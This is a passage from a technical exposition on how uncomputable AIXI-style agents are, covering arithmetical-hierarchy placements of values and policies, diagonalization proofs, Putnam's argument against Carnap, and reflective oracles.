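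We can still approximate the iterative value from above with a halting oracle. For each m, we credit every history that reaches step m with the most reward it could still collect, Γₘ₊₁. The highest expected total under this rule is an upper bound on the iterative value. The bound never rises as m grows, because some histories end before the next step and the others collect no more than we credited them with. It converges to the iterative value because Γₘ₊₁ shrinks to 0. A machine with a halting oracle can compute each bound to any precision, so the iterative value is Π2-computable, like the measure mixture M̄. Leike and Hutter place it at the same level using a formula for "the value is below q". They corrected their proof for the journal version after Valenti pointed out a problem.

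With a finite lifetime there is no limit over m. The iterative value is then limit computable, like the recursive one.

### Ties between actions

The last step, choosing an action from the values, can raise the agent's level in the arithmetical hierarchy by one. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, and a program's estimates approach this value as follows.

| Stage | Estimate for α | Estimate for β | Leader |
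|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.450 | β |
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.450 | α |
| 30 | 0.490 | 0.495 | β |
| 40 | 0.499 | 0.495 | α |

If the lead keeps changing in this way, an agent that follows the current leader never settles on an action, although either would be optimal.

We can get a definite policy by ranking the actions in advance and breaking ties in favor of the higher-ranked one. If α ranks first, the agent takes α exactly when α's value is at least β's. For limit computable values this is a Π2 statement, which a machine with the oracle 0″ can decide. With more actions, the machine compares them in pairs. In general, if the value is Δn-computable, some optimal policy is Δn+1. The recursive value is Δ2-computable, so recursive AIXI is Δ3. The iterative value is Π2-computable and therefore Δ3-computable, so iterative AIXI is Δ4.

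Both actions have the same denominator, so we can skip the division and compare the numerators N(h, α) and N(h, β) directly. But deciding whether one lower semicomputable number is at least as large as another is still a Π2 problem.

"AIXI is Δ3" means that *some* optimal policy is Δ3. In an environment that never gives reward, every policy is optimal, including policies outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

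Ties raise the level only if there are infinitely many. If a universal mixture produced ties after only finitely many histories, a finite table could store the choices for those histories, and the policy would be at the same level as the value. For iterative AIXI, Leike and Hutter leave open whether any universal mixture produces infinitely many ties and whether any produces only finitely many. The next section proves that, for some environments, ties do prevent any limit computable method from computing the optimal policy.

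### Settling for nearly optimal actions

An agent that accepts a small loss does not need to know whether two values are equal. If it can tolerate estimates that are off by up to 0.02, a machine with a halting oracle can look for a stage after which no estimate moves by more than 0.02, and then choose the action that leads at that stage. In the table, the estimate for β still rises by 0.05 after stage 20, so the first such stage is 30, where the machine chooses β and stops.

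By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can do the same with finitely many changes of mind. At each stage s, it finds the earliest listed stage since which no estimate has moved by more than 0.02, and picks the action that was leading at that stage. It starts with β, switches to α at stage 20 when α's estimate jumps by 0.09, and returns to β at stage 30. It then keeps β permanently, even though α overtakes β at stage 40, because it uses the leader at the earlier stage it found rather than the current leader.

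An ε-optimal policy must keep its total loss below ε after every history, and small losses at each step can add up. For example, suppose an agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.99 can either stop, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves the choice open. Stopping now is worth 1, and stopping one step later is worth 0.99. An agent whose estimates are off by up to 0.01 might estimate these values as 0.991 and 0.995, so it waits. If it makes the same error at every step, it waits forever and gets no reward.

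Leike and Hutter's proof bounds only the loss from a single step, but we can repair it by shrinking the tolerance at each step. If the agent loses less than ε · 2^(−t) at step t, its total loss is less than ε. A halting oracle is still enough to estimate each value to within half that tolerance, so ε-optimal recursive AIXI is Δ2. The total loss from step t onward also goes to 0 as t grows. For the iterative value, choosing an action within ε of the best requires the oracle 0″, which gives Δ3.

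### AIMU

In a known environment μ that is a measure, everything moves down one level. If the discount weights and their total are estimable, a program can ignore all steps beyond the point where the remaining weight is too small to matter, and compute the rest by a finite search over estimable numbers. The value is therefore estimable, and an ε-optimal policy is computable. But with a discount constant of 0.99 and a precision of one percent, the search must extend 459 steps ahead, and with two actions and four percepts there are more than 10^414 histories of that length.

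The program must find a positive lower bound on μ(h) before it can divide by μ(h). If μ(h) = 0, it searches forever, so "computable" here covers only histories with positive probability under μ.

Exact ties still make the optimal policy uncomputable for some measures, but a halting oracle can detect them, so AIMU is Δ2. With two actions, an ordinary program needs to change its answer at most once per history. It starts with the higher-ranked action and switches only if its estimates prove that the other is better.

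The table lists the upper bounds. For finite lifetimes, the lifetime is an input.

| Agent | Lifetime | Value | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AIXI and AINU | unlimited | Π2 | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| Iterative AIXI and AINU | finite | Δ2 | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| Recursive AIXI and AINU | unlimited or finite | Δ2 | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIMU | unlimited or finite | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ1 |

### What an ending is worth

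Under the recursive value, an agent keeps the rewards it has collected when the environment ends, and gets 0 from then on. Whether the ending is bad for the agent depends on the other rewards. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, always choosing the safe action 1 had a value of 1, and always choosing action 2, which risks ending the environment at every step, had a value of 2/3. If we subtract 2 from every reward, action 1 gives −1 at every step and has a value of −1, while action 2 gives 0 until the environment ends and has a value of 0, so the agent now prefers action 2. In an environment that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's preferences.

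Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then allows any way of distributing it over the possible continuations and judges a policy by the least favourable distribution. The resulting value is a Choquet integral, a form of expectation for probabilities that are not additive. If rewards are nonnegative and 0 is among them, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, and the Choquet integral equals the recursive value.

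If 0 is not a possible reward, the two can recommend different actions. In the original example the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives reward 1 forever. Let v be the value of always choosing action 2. Half the time, the first percept is missing and the worst continuation has value 1. Otherwise the agent gets 2 · 1/2 = 1 and faces the same situation at half the weight. So v = 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 + v/2), which gives v = 4/3, and action 2 is now better than action 1.

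The same approach works for goals other than a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter allow any utility function on infinite histories that is nonnegative, lower semicomputable and continuous. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if the agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, pressing one step later is always better.

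They prove that the best achievable Choquet value at the start is lower semicomputable for every lower semicomputable environment. Updating on a history means dividing by its probability, and the result may not be lower semicomputable. But the agent can maximize the value without dividing, just as we compared numerators above. If the utility also covers histories that end, and an ending can be better than the worst continuation, the value need not be lower semicomputable. With rewards of 0 and −1 and the usual rule for endings, it is upper semicomputable and typically not lower semicomputable.

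This result does not lower AIXI's placement, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, because the ε-optimal version already required only a limit computable value. However, values with lower bounds help to prove that AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges if its proof system is strong enough.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have done. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore rewards and act to learn about their environment. There are two main kinds:

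- An entropy-seeking agent maximizes the entropy of its future percepts, a measure of how unpredictable they are to it.
- An information-seeking agent maximizes how much it expects its percepts to change the weights it gives to different environments.

A fair coin gives an entropy-seeking agent one bit of entropy per flip forever, so the agent may keep watching the coin and learn nothing. An information-seeking agent has no reason to watch a coin that it already knows to be fair.

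Both definitions use ξnorm, the mixture with its missing probability redistributed. Leike and Hutter show that without this normalization, the agent can prefer an action that cannot distinguish between environments. Suppose two environments are equally likely. With probability 0.1, action α returns 0 in one and 1 in the other. With probability 0.5, action β returns 0 in both. Otherwise the environment ends. Without normalization, α scores 0.1 · log₂ 20, about 0.43 bits, and β scores 0.5 bits, so the agent chooses β. With normalization, α scores 1 bit and β scores 0.

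If these agents look ahead to a computable horizon, their values are limit computable. The entropy-seeking value is limit computable because its formula uses only finitely many sums, products, quotients and logarithms of limit computable numbers. The information-seeking value also sums over infinitely many environments, but those late in the list have so little total weight that the bound on their contribution shrinks to 0 further down the list. Optimal policies are therefore Δ3 and ε-optimal policies are Δ2, as for recursive AIXI.

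For an unlimited, discounted future, Leike and Hutter get only Δ4 and Δ3, because they cannot assume that the value rises with the horizon. For entropy, whether the extra level is needed depends on how we discount. If we weight the entropy of each percept by γₜ, step t adds at most γₜ times the logarithm of the number of percepts. The total added after step m then has a bound that shrinks to 0 as m grows, so the value stays at Δ2.

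Some exploration objectives are uncomputable even with only two worlds, both deterministic and computable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves this using a policy that waits until a given program halts and then takes an action called "reveal". The proof covers a class of objectives that rank revealing above waiting forever and respect a certain ordering of policies. No algorithm can evaluate such an objective to any requested accuracy for every computable policy. Discounted reward avoids the problem because a very late revelation is worth almost nothing. The result concerns evaluating arbitrary policies, so an algorithm may still be able to choose a good one from a restricted class.

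### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp combines AIXI with an information-seeking agent. It is designed for weak asymptotic optimality, which means the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value, averaged over all steps so far, goes to 0. AIXI does not achieve this, because it explores too little to overcome a bad prior.

BayesExp has a threshold εₜ that shrinks over time, and an effective horizon Hₜ, the number of steps after which at most a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight is left. At step t, it does one of two things:

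1. If the most information it can expect to gain within the horizon exceeds εₜ, it follows an optimal information-seeking policy for Hₜ steps.
2. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one step.

BayesExp is Δ3 because it relies on both an optimal information-seeking policy and AIXI. Leike and Hutter do not know whether it is limit computable, but expect that it is not. Their limit computable variant instead uses an εₜ/2-optimal information-seeking policy and a 2^(−t)-optimal version of AIXI.

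The comparison with εₜ needs the same care as a tie, because the expected information might equal εₜ exactly. The agent can instead estimate the expected information to within εₜ/8 and explore if the estimate exceeds 7εₜ/8. It then explores only if the expected information is more than 3εₜ/4, and acts like AIXI only if it is at most εₜ. An εₜ/2-optimal policy still gains more than εₜ/4 in expectation in each exploration phase, so only a constant in the proof changes.

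The variant is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if Hₜ/(t · εₜ) goes to 0. Roughly, the agent has a limited amount to learn about the true environment, so exploration phases that each yield about εₜ of information can occur only about 1/εₜ times. Each phase lasts Hₜ steps, so the ratio is roughly the share of time spent exploring.

With a geometric discount factor of 0.99 and εₜ = 1/√t, the horizon is 688 steps at t = 10⁶, and the ratio of the horizon to √t is about 0.69. At t = 10¹⁰ the ratio is about 0.01. No policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows in proportion to t, as it does when the discount weights fall like a power of t.

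## Proving that a placement cannot be lowered

A program or oracle machine that approximates an object gives an upper bound on the object's level. To prove that the level cannot be lowered, we must rule out every method at a lower level. One technique, diagonalization, assumes such a method exists and constructs a sequence or environment on which it fails. The other encodes a hard set into a machine or environment, so that such a method could answer questions about the set that no method at its level can answer.

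### A sequence that M cannot predict

Suppose M were estimable. Because M(x) is never 0, a program could also approximate M's predictions to any precision. Putnam's construction would then give a computable sequence z in which every bit has a predicted probability below 0.6.

Each new bit multiplies M by less than 0.6. But z is computable, so the measure μ that gives z probability 1 is computable too, and M is at least w · μ for some positive weight w. For every t ≥ 1 we get

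0.6^t > M(z₁…zₜ) ≥ w · μ(z₁…zₜ) = w,

which is false for large t. If w is 2^(−20), for example, the inequality fails from t = 28 onward. Leike and Hutter use the threshold 1/2, which gives 2^(−t) in place of 0.6^t, but an estimable function does not always let a program decide whether a value exceeds exactly 1/2.

The weight w is positive for every universal machine, so the proof covers all of them. It also covers Mnorm, because Mnorm is never smaller than M. Since Mnorm is a measure, it is not upper semicomputable either.

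A machine with a halting oracle can approximate M and construct z in the same way. This leads to no contradiction, because z is then only limit computable, and M need not give positive weight to a measure concentrated on such a sequence. Ord and Kieu argue more generally in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a diagonal argument yields a contradiction only if the type of machine in question can compute its own diagonal function.

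### An environment that rewards only deviation

The proof that no program computes AIXI's policy uses the same idea. Suppose a computable policy π were optimal for ξ. Let μ be the environment, with weight w in ξ, that gives reward 0 until the agent deviates from π and reward 1 forever after. We still need to show that following π eventually becomes worth less than w, while deviating stays worth at least w.

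Let hₜ be the history of the first t steps when π acts in μ. We measure values as shares of the most the agent could still collect, and compare two options after hₜ:

- **Continuing with π.** The probability ξ(hₜ) never rises as t grows, and it stays at or above w because μ(hₜ) = 1. It therefore converges to some L ≥ w. The probability that continuing with π ever produces anything other than the zero-reward percepts of μ is at most 1 − L/ξ(hₜ). This bound goes to 0, and so does the value of π.
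- **Deviating now.** This has value 1 in μ, and the share of μ in the mixture after hₜ is w/ξ(hₜ), which is at least w. Deviating is therefore worth at least w.

Once the value of π falls below w, π is not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. If L is 0.2 and w is 0.001, this happens by the time ξ(hₜ) falls below 0.2002. Leike and Hutter get the first bound from Hutter's general theorem that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value.

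The proof works for every universal machine and every way of breaking ties. But it does not rule out a computable ε-optimal policy for a fixed ε, because the environment constructed against that policy may have weight below ε.

The construction does rule out a single program that computes a 2^(−k)-optimal policy for every k = 1, 2, 3, ... Let μₖ be the environment constructed against the k-th policy. An environment that picks k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) and then behaves like μₖ has some fixed weight c in ξ. Deviating from the k-th policy in μₖ is therefore always worth at least c/(k(k + 1)), while the value of following it goes to 0. For large k, the policy loses more than the 2^(−k) allowed.

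### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Carnap's inductive logic was meant to assign each hypothesis a degree of confirmation by the evidence. In the case Putnam considered in 1963, individuals come in a fixed order and each either has a property G or lacks it, so the data amount to a sequence of bits. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam set two conditions:

1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability that the next individual fits the pattern must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.
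2. For every computable pattern that fits the data so far, we must be able to compute a number m such that, if the next m individuals fit as well, the probability that the one after them fits exceeds 1/2.

The second condition is weaker than requiring computable probabilities, but it is still incompatible with the first. Given any data so far, we compute m for the pattern on which every later individual has G. We then add m individuals that have G and one that lacks it, and repeat. The resulting pattern is computable, but infinitely often its next individual has a probability below 1/2. The earlier proof that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable has the same structure, except that there we search for a suitable place instead of computing m.

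Putnam concluded that there can be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume an order among individuals. He also wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which each individual depends on a fixed number of individuals just before it. This excludes Putnam's example, the law that individuals at prime-numbered positions are red, which Carnap thought no physicist would take seriously. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must also be able to establish it.

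Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction. A program can list the deterministic laws of finite span and mix them into a computable predictor, and the sequence constructed against this predictor follows none of these laws.

Putnam thought that the problem was specific to probability functions. The hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists accept the first proposed hypothesis that the data have not refuted, will eventually settle on the true hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that this is a framework for methods, not a specific method. Once a program determines which hypotheses come up and in what order, the diagonal construction yields a computable pattern that is not among them. A mixture over the same hypotheses would do no worse than the hypothetico-deductive method.

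### Choosing a class of hypotheses

No computable mixture includes every computable measure. Levin's larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, contains its own universal mixture M. Diagonalization fails for this class for the same reason that it fails for programs that may not halt. If fₙ is the partial function computed by program n, then some program d computes g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. The equation f_d(d) = f_d(d) + 1 shows only that program d does not halt on input d. Similarly, a program that tries to print only bits with low probability under M may wait forever for proof that a probability is low, and so print only a finite string.

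Sterkenburg distinguishes two reasons for wanting a universal predictor. One is reliability, which means success on all computable data and assumes that nature produces only computable data. The other is optimality, which means doing well whenever any possible method does and assumes only that people are limited to computable methods. Sterkenburg compares optimality to Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction as a method that works if any method works.

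A mixture over the computable measures is enough for reliability alone. M would be optimal only if its predictor were itself a possible method, and Sterkenburg's argument about conditional probabilities suggests it is not. Someone could still defend M as the best compromise, since it is nearly computable and covers only slightly more than the computable measures. Sterkenburg replies that one could equally say M fails both of Putnam's conditions, and concludes that no universal method exists.

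He adds that anyone who predicts with M has to decide when to stop improving the approximation. If a program makes this decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber studied larger classes defined by machines that can revise their output. The class of all limit computable semimeasures has no universal member, because Putnam's construction with a halting oracle rules out every candidate.

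A smaller class, defined by machines that may replace their output only with something later in dictionary order, does have a universal member. One such machine starts with all zeros and changes the e-th bit to 1 if program e halts, so its output converges to the sequence that records which programs halt. For these machines, the probability that the output reaches or passes x in dictionary order is lower semicomputable. The probability of x itself is the difference between two such probabilities, so it is limit computable.

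Sterkenburg's objection applies to this class too. The universal member's predictions are limit computable but not universal among limit computable predictions. Sterkenburg concludes that this general strategy for evading Putnam's argument "ultimately still succumbs to diagonalization". Reflective oracles, which the next section covers, avoid the contradiction by randomizing in borderline cases.

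Making the language of hypotheses richer can put a prior above every level of the hierarchy. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from Putnam's demand that the language be able to express scientific hypotheses, which they take to require at least arithmetic. Suppose a prior gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. For each k, the statement that a given number is in ∅⁽ᵏ⁾ can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, so a machine that approximated the prior to within 1/3 could decide every ∅⁽ᵏ⁾. No machine with an oracle from the hierarchy can decide all of these sets, so none can approximate the prior that closely.

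Mercier and colleagues prove this using Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic. If priors only have to assign probability 1 to what a theory proves, some have a level in the hierarchy, but none is computable.

### Coding a hard set into a machine

The measure mixture M̄(x) is the probability that the universal machine prints an infinite output starting with x. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine for which M̄ is not limit computable. Their proof works with any set that is Π2 but not Δ2, such as Tot, the set of programs that halt on every input.

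For each n, let pₙ be a program that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, and then runs program n on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, one after another. Each time a run halts, pₙ prints another zero. So pₙ prints forever if and only if n is in Tot. Now let U be any universal machine, and define a new machine U′ by what it does after reading the first bits of its input:

- After n + 1 ones and a zero, it runs pₙ.
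- After 00, it behaves like U.
- After 01, it behaves like U but flips every output bit.

U′ is universal because of the second rule. We compare the probabilities that it prints an infinite output starting with one of two strings:

- xₙ, which consists of n + 1 ones and a zero,
- yₙ, which consists of n + 1 zeros and a one.

We don't know how much U contributes to either probability. But flipping the bits of xₙ gives yₙ, so the two copies of U together contribute the same amount to both. The only other contribution comes from pₙ, which U′ runs with probability 2^(−n−2) and which can add only to the probability of xₙ. Therefore

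M̄(xₙ) − M̄(yₙ) = 2^(−n−2) if n is in Tot, and 0 otherwise.

If M̄ were limit computable, we could guess whether n is in Tot by checking whether the current guess for this difference is above 2^(−n−3), halfway between the two possible values. For n = 3, the difference is either 1/32 or 0, and we compare the guess with 1/64. The guesses converge to one of the two values, so they eventually stay on the correct side of the halfway point. This would make Tot limit computable, which it is not. (The last formula in Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof subtracts the two terms in the wrong order.)

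The proof that M̄norm is not limit computable uses the same machine. M̄norm is M̄ divided by the probability c that the machine prints forever. Since c is less than 1, the difference for M̄norm is either 0 or more than 2^(−n−2), so the same test works. The predictions of M̄ after the empty string are the values of M̄norm, so they are not limit computable either.

Leike and Hutter leave open whether these bounds hold for every universal machine. For M̄ they do, because the number c = M̄(empty string) is never limit computable. Let Dₙ be the probability that U prints at least n symbols. As n grows, Dₙ falls to c. We suppose that c is limit computable and derive a contradiction:

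1. A machine with a halting oracle can then find, for each j, a number n(j) for which D₍ₙ₍ⱼ₎₎ − c is less than 4^(−j). By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can guess n(j) with finitely many changes of mind.
2. Let T be a machine that reads j ones and a zero and then keeps revising its guess for n(j), printing zeros whenever it has printed fewer symbols than the current guess. It prints at least n(j) symbols but only finitely many.
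3. Some string q makes U behave like T. Inputs that start with q, j ones and a zero have probability 2^(−|q|−j−1). They count toward D₍ₙ₍ⱼ₎₎ but not toward c, so D₍ₙ₍ⱼ₎₎ − c is at least 2^(−|q|−j−1).

For j > |q| + 1, this is greater than 4^(−j), which contradicts step 1. The argument does not settle the question for M̄norm, whose value on the empty string is always 1.

### Making ε-optimal AIXI solve the halting problem

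To code a set into AIXI's decisions, Leike and Hutter change the universal mixture so that one specially built environment ν has a large weight. Suppose there are two actions, α and β. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ until the observations so far are n ones followed by a zero, for some n. The agent's next action then determines everything that follows:

- α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step.
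- β gives a reward of 1 at every step if program n halts on its own number. Otherwise the environment ends.

We can approximate ν from below by giving the outcome of β probability 0 until we see program n halt. So ν is lower semicomputable, and so is the new mixture

ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + 1/8 · ξ.

Every environment still has positive weight in ξ′ because it has positive weight in ξ. The weights need not add to 1, since a universal mixture may be a semimeasure. ν and ξ agree up to the decision, so the history does not change their relative weights.

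We know each action's value in ν, but for ξ we know only that the value is between 0 and 1. With the weights 1/2 and 1/8, this gives the following bounds.

| Program n | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| halts | at most 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/8 = 3/8 | at least 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 |
| runs forever | at least 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 | at most 1/8 |

In both cases the better action is worth at least 1/8 more than the other. (If we rescale the weights to 4/5 and 1/5 so that they sum to 1, the gap is at least 1/5.) A policy that is ε-optimal for ε = 1/9 can lose at most 1/9, which is less than 1/8, so it must choose β if program n halts and α if it does not. We can therefore solve the halting problem by writing down a history with the right observations and looking up the policy's action, which makes the policy Σ1-hard.

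The proof depends on the large weight of ν. With an ordinary universal machine, ν might have weight 2^(−100), and the uncertainty about the other environments would hide its effect. A smaller ε would not help, because they could still favor either action by more than 2^(−100).

For the iterative value, Leike and Hutter let β give a reward of 1 at step t only if program n halts on every input up to t, and end the environment at the first failure. This value does not count rewards if the environment later ends, so β is worth 1 in ν if n is in Tot and 0 otherwise. With the same weights and ε as before, it follows that ε-optimal iterative AIXI can be Π2-hard.

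### Environments that produce ties

For exactly optimal policies, a tie between actions can encode a harder problem. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that first uses coin flips to generate a random n, showing the agent n ones and then a zero, with no reward. The agent then chooses between actions α and β. If it chooses β, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it chooses α, the environment picks an input i with probability 2^(−i−1), gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts on i, and ends otherwise.

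In this environment β is worth 1, and α is worth 1 minus the total weight of the inputs on which program n runs forever. So the two actions tie exactly when n is in Tot. If the agent breaks ties in favor of α, it takes α if and only if n is in Tot, so AINU is Π2-hard.

This result depends on how the agent breaks ties, because the computable policy of always taking β is also optimal here. To extend the result to every optimal policy, we need an environment in which each of α and β is sometimes strictly better and no simple rule separates these cases.

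We start with AIMU. Let B be the set of programs that output 0 when run on their own number, and C the set of those that output 1. No computable set D contains all of B and none of C. If such a D existed, some program d would output 1 on the members of D and 0 on everything else. If d were in D, it would output 1 on its own number and so be in C, which D excludes. If d were not in D, it would output 0 on its own number and so be in B, which D contains.

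Suppose coin flips select n as before. Action α gives a single reward of 1, s steps later, if program n outputs 0 on its own number after exactly s steps. Action β does the same for output 1. This environment is an estimable measure. Every optimal policy takes α for programs in B and β for programs in C, however it breaks ties, so no optimal policy is computable. AIMU's placement at Δ2 therefore cannot be lowered for this environment.

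For AINU, we define B and C with programs that use a halting oracle. Both sets are then Σ2, and the same argument shows that no limit computable set separates them. The complement of C is Π2, so n is outside C exactly when a certain search succeeds for every natural number i. If the agent chooses α, the environment picks i with probability 2^(−i−1). It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the i-th search succeeds, and ends otherwise. So α is worth 1 if n is outside C and less than 1 otherwise. In the same way, β is worth 1 if n is outside B and less than 1 otherwise. Every optimal policy therefore separates B from C, so no optimal policy for this environment is limit computable.

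For iterative AINU, Leike and Hutter reach Σ3-hardness with an environment that also starts by selecting n. Action α gives no reward. If the agent takes β, the environment picks a number i and gives a reward of 1 at each step as long as program n halts on the next input from i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on. At the first input on which it does not halt, the environment ends. (They write this for an arbitrary Σ3 set, and this version uses Cof, the set of programs that halt on all but finitely many inputs.)

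Under the iterative value, β has nonzero value only if, for some i, the rewards never stop. That happens exactly when n is in Cof, so an agent that takes α in ties solves a Σ3-complete problem. Under the recursive value, rewards before an ending count, so β is better if program n halts on even one input, which is only a Σ1 question. If ties went to β, always taking β would again be optimal. We can avoid this dependence on tie-breaking as before, by using α and β to test membership in two disjoint Σ3 sets that no Δ3 set separates.

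### The gap for exactly optimal AIXI

Leike and Hutter's table for the recursive value places exactly optimal AIXI at Δ3 and lists it as Σ1-hard, but a Σ1-hard policy could still be limit computable. They state in the abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the iterative version. The environment used to prove the stronger hardness result for AINU does not directly give the same result for AIXI, because AIXI averages over all environments, and the others would normally break the tie between actions.

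The mirror image from the proof about M̄ closes the gap for a suitably chosen universal mixture. Let ξ* behave like ξ, except that it swaps the effects of α and β on the decision after n ones and a zero, for every n. Let ν be the environment built from the two inseparable Σ2 sets, and define

ξ″ = 1/2 · ν + 1/4 · ξ + 1/4 · ξ*.

The mixture ξ″ is universal because it contains ξ. At each of these decisions, α and β have the same value in the combined part made of ξ and ξ*, because swapping α and β only exchanges ξ with ξ*. In ν, the rewards after the decision do not depend on the agent's later actions, so the agent can plan those actions for ξ and ξ* alone. Therefore α and β always rank the same way under ξ″ as under ν. No optimal policy for ξ″ is limit computable, so Δ3 is the lowest correct level for this mixture.

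The mirror image also shows that iterative AIXI can have infinitely many ties under some universal mixture, which Leike and Hutter left as an open question. Under 1/2 · ξ + 1/2 · ξ*, the two actions tie at all of these decisions. If we combine ξ and ξ* with the environment built from inseparable Σ3 sets, no optimal iterative policy is Δ3, so Δ4 is also the lowest possible placement for some universal mixture.

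| Result | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| M is not estimable | every universal machine |
| M̄ is not limit computable | every universal machine |
| M̄norm is not limit computable | a chosen machine |
| No optimal policy for AIXI is computable | every universal machine |
| No optimal policy for AIXI is limit computable | a chosen universal mixture |
| 1/9-optimal AIXI is Σ1-hard | a chosen universal mixture |
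| 1/9-optimal iterative AIXI is Π2-hard | a chosen universal mixture |
| No optimal policy for AINU is limit computable | a chosen environment |
| Iterative AINU is Σ3-hard | a chosen environment, with ties going to α |

For an arbitrary universal machine, these proofs show only that exactly optimal AIXI is not computable. They do not rule out a universal mixture with finitely many ties, for which an optimal policy would be limit computable.

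## Reflective oracles and their degree of uncomputability

A machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but it cannot in general predict a machine that has the same oracle. If agents use such oracles to make predictions, each agent needs a stronger oracle than any agent it models, so two agents cannot model each other.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic machines that know each other's program text. If each could predict the other, the first would match the second's choice and the second would choose the opposite of the first's, but no pair of choices satisfies both conditions. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Giving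 both players a halting oracle does not help, because each would then have to predict a machine with the same oracle.

Giving both players a stronger oracle recreates the same problem at a higher level. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same pattern for prediction. Any deterministic oracle A has its own counterpart of M, whose predictions no machine with A can approximate to arbitrary precision. A machine with the jump A′ can, but A′ also has its own counterpart of M, whose predictions no machine with A′ can approximate to arbitrary precision.

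A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It answers questions about machines that may query the same oracle, and it may answer some of these questions at random.

### The definition

The machines here can flip coins and query an oracle O. Given a string x, a machine T outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Let P₁ be the probability that T outputs 1 on x when O answers its queries, and P₀ the probability that it outputs 0. The probability that T runs forever is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

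A query is the question "does machine T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and O(T, x, p) is the probability that it answers 1. A machine that repeats a query gets an independent answer each time.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call O reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

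- If P₁ > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
- If P₀ > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 if p is above 0.7. From 0.5 to 0.7 it may give either answer or randomize. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle has this choice only when p equals P₁. The original definition by Fallenstein and colleagues covers only queries about machines that output 0 or 1 with probability 1, so it allows a choice only when p equals P₁.

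The definition requires O's answers to be consistent with the behavior they produce. It does not tell us how to find those answers, because P₁ and P₀ themselves depend on O. Fallenstein and colleagues first proved, with a fixed-point theorem, that at least one oracle meets the consistency requirement.

### A machine that does the opposite

Let T be a machine that queries O about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let r be the probability that O answers 1. Then P₁ = 1 − r and P₀ = r.

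- If r < 1/2, then P₁ > 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which means r = 1.
- If r > 1/2, then P₀ > 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which means r = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so r must be 1/2. This value is consistent, because P₁ and P₀ are then both 1/2 and neither condition applies. Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin flip.

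The oracle's answer probabilities depend on the threshold. If T makes the query with p = 0.9, the oracle must, by the same reasoning, answer 1 with probability 0.1. The probability can also be irrational. If T makes the query with p = 1/2 twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0, then P₁ = (1 − r)², which must equal 1/2, so r is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. A program that tries to construct a reflective oracle can therefore only approximate some of its answer probabilities.

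An answer of 1 does not show that a machine halts, because the oracle may give any answer about a machine that runs forever. Consider a machine that queries O about itself with p = 1/2, runs forever if the answer is 1 and outputs 1 if the answer is 0. An oracle that always answers 1 to this query is consistent, although the machine then never outputs anything.

### A stricter definition

For a machine that may run forever, the two conditions allow the oracle to give contradictory answers. In the example with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, it may answer 0 at p = 0.55 ("not more than 0.55") and 1 at p = 0.65 ("more than 0.65").

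*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* rules this out with step reflective oracles. For each T and x, such an oracle must have a single threshold q, from P₁ to 1 − P₀ inclusive. It answers 1 when p < q and 0 when p > q, and may randomize only at p = q.

A machine can find q by binary search, halving the interval with each query. If q is 0.6, the answers at 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 are 1, 0 and 0, so q lies between 1/2 and 5/8. If a query equals q, the answer is random, but q remains in the interval either way.

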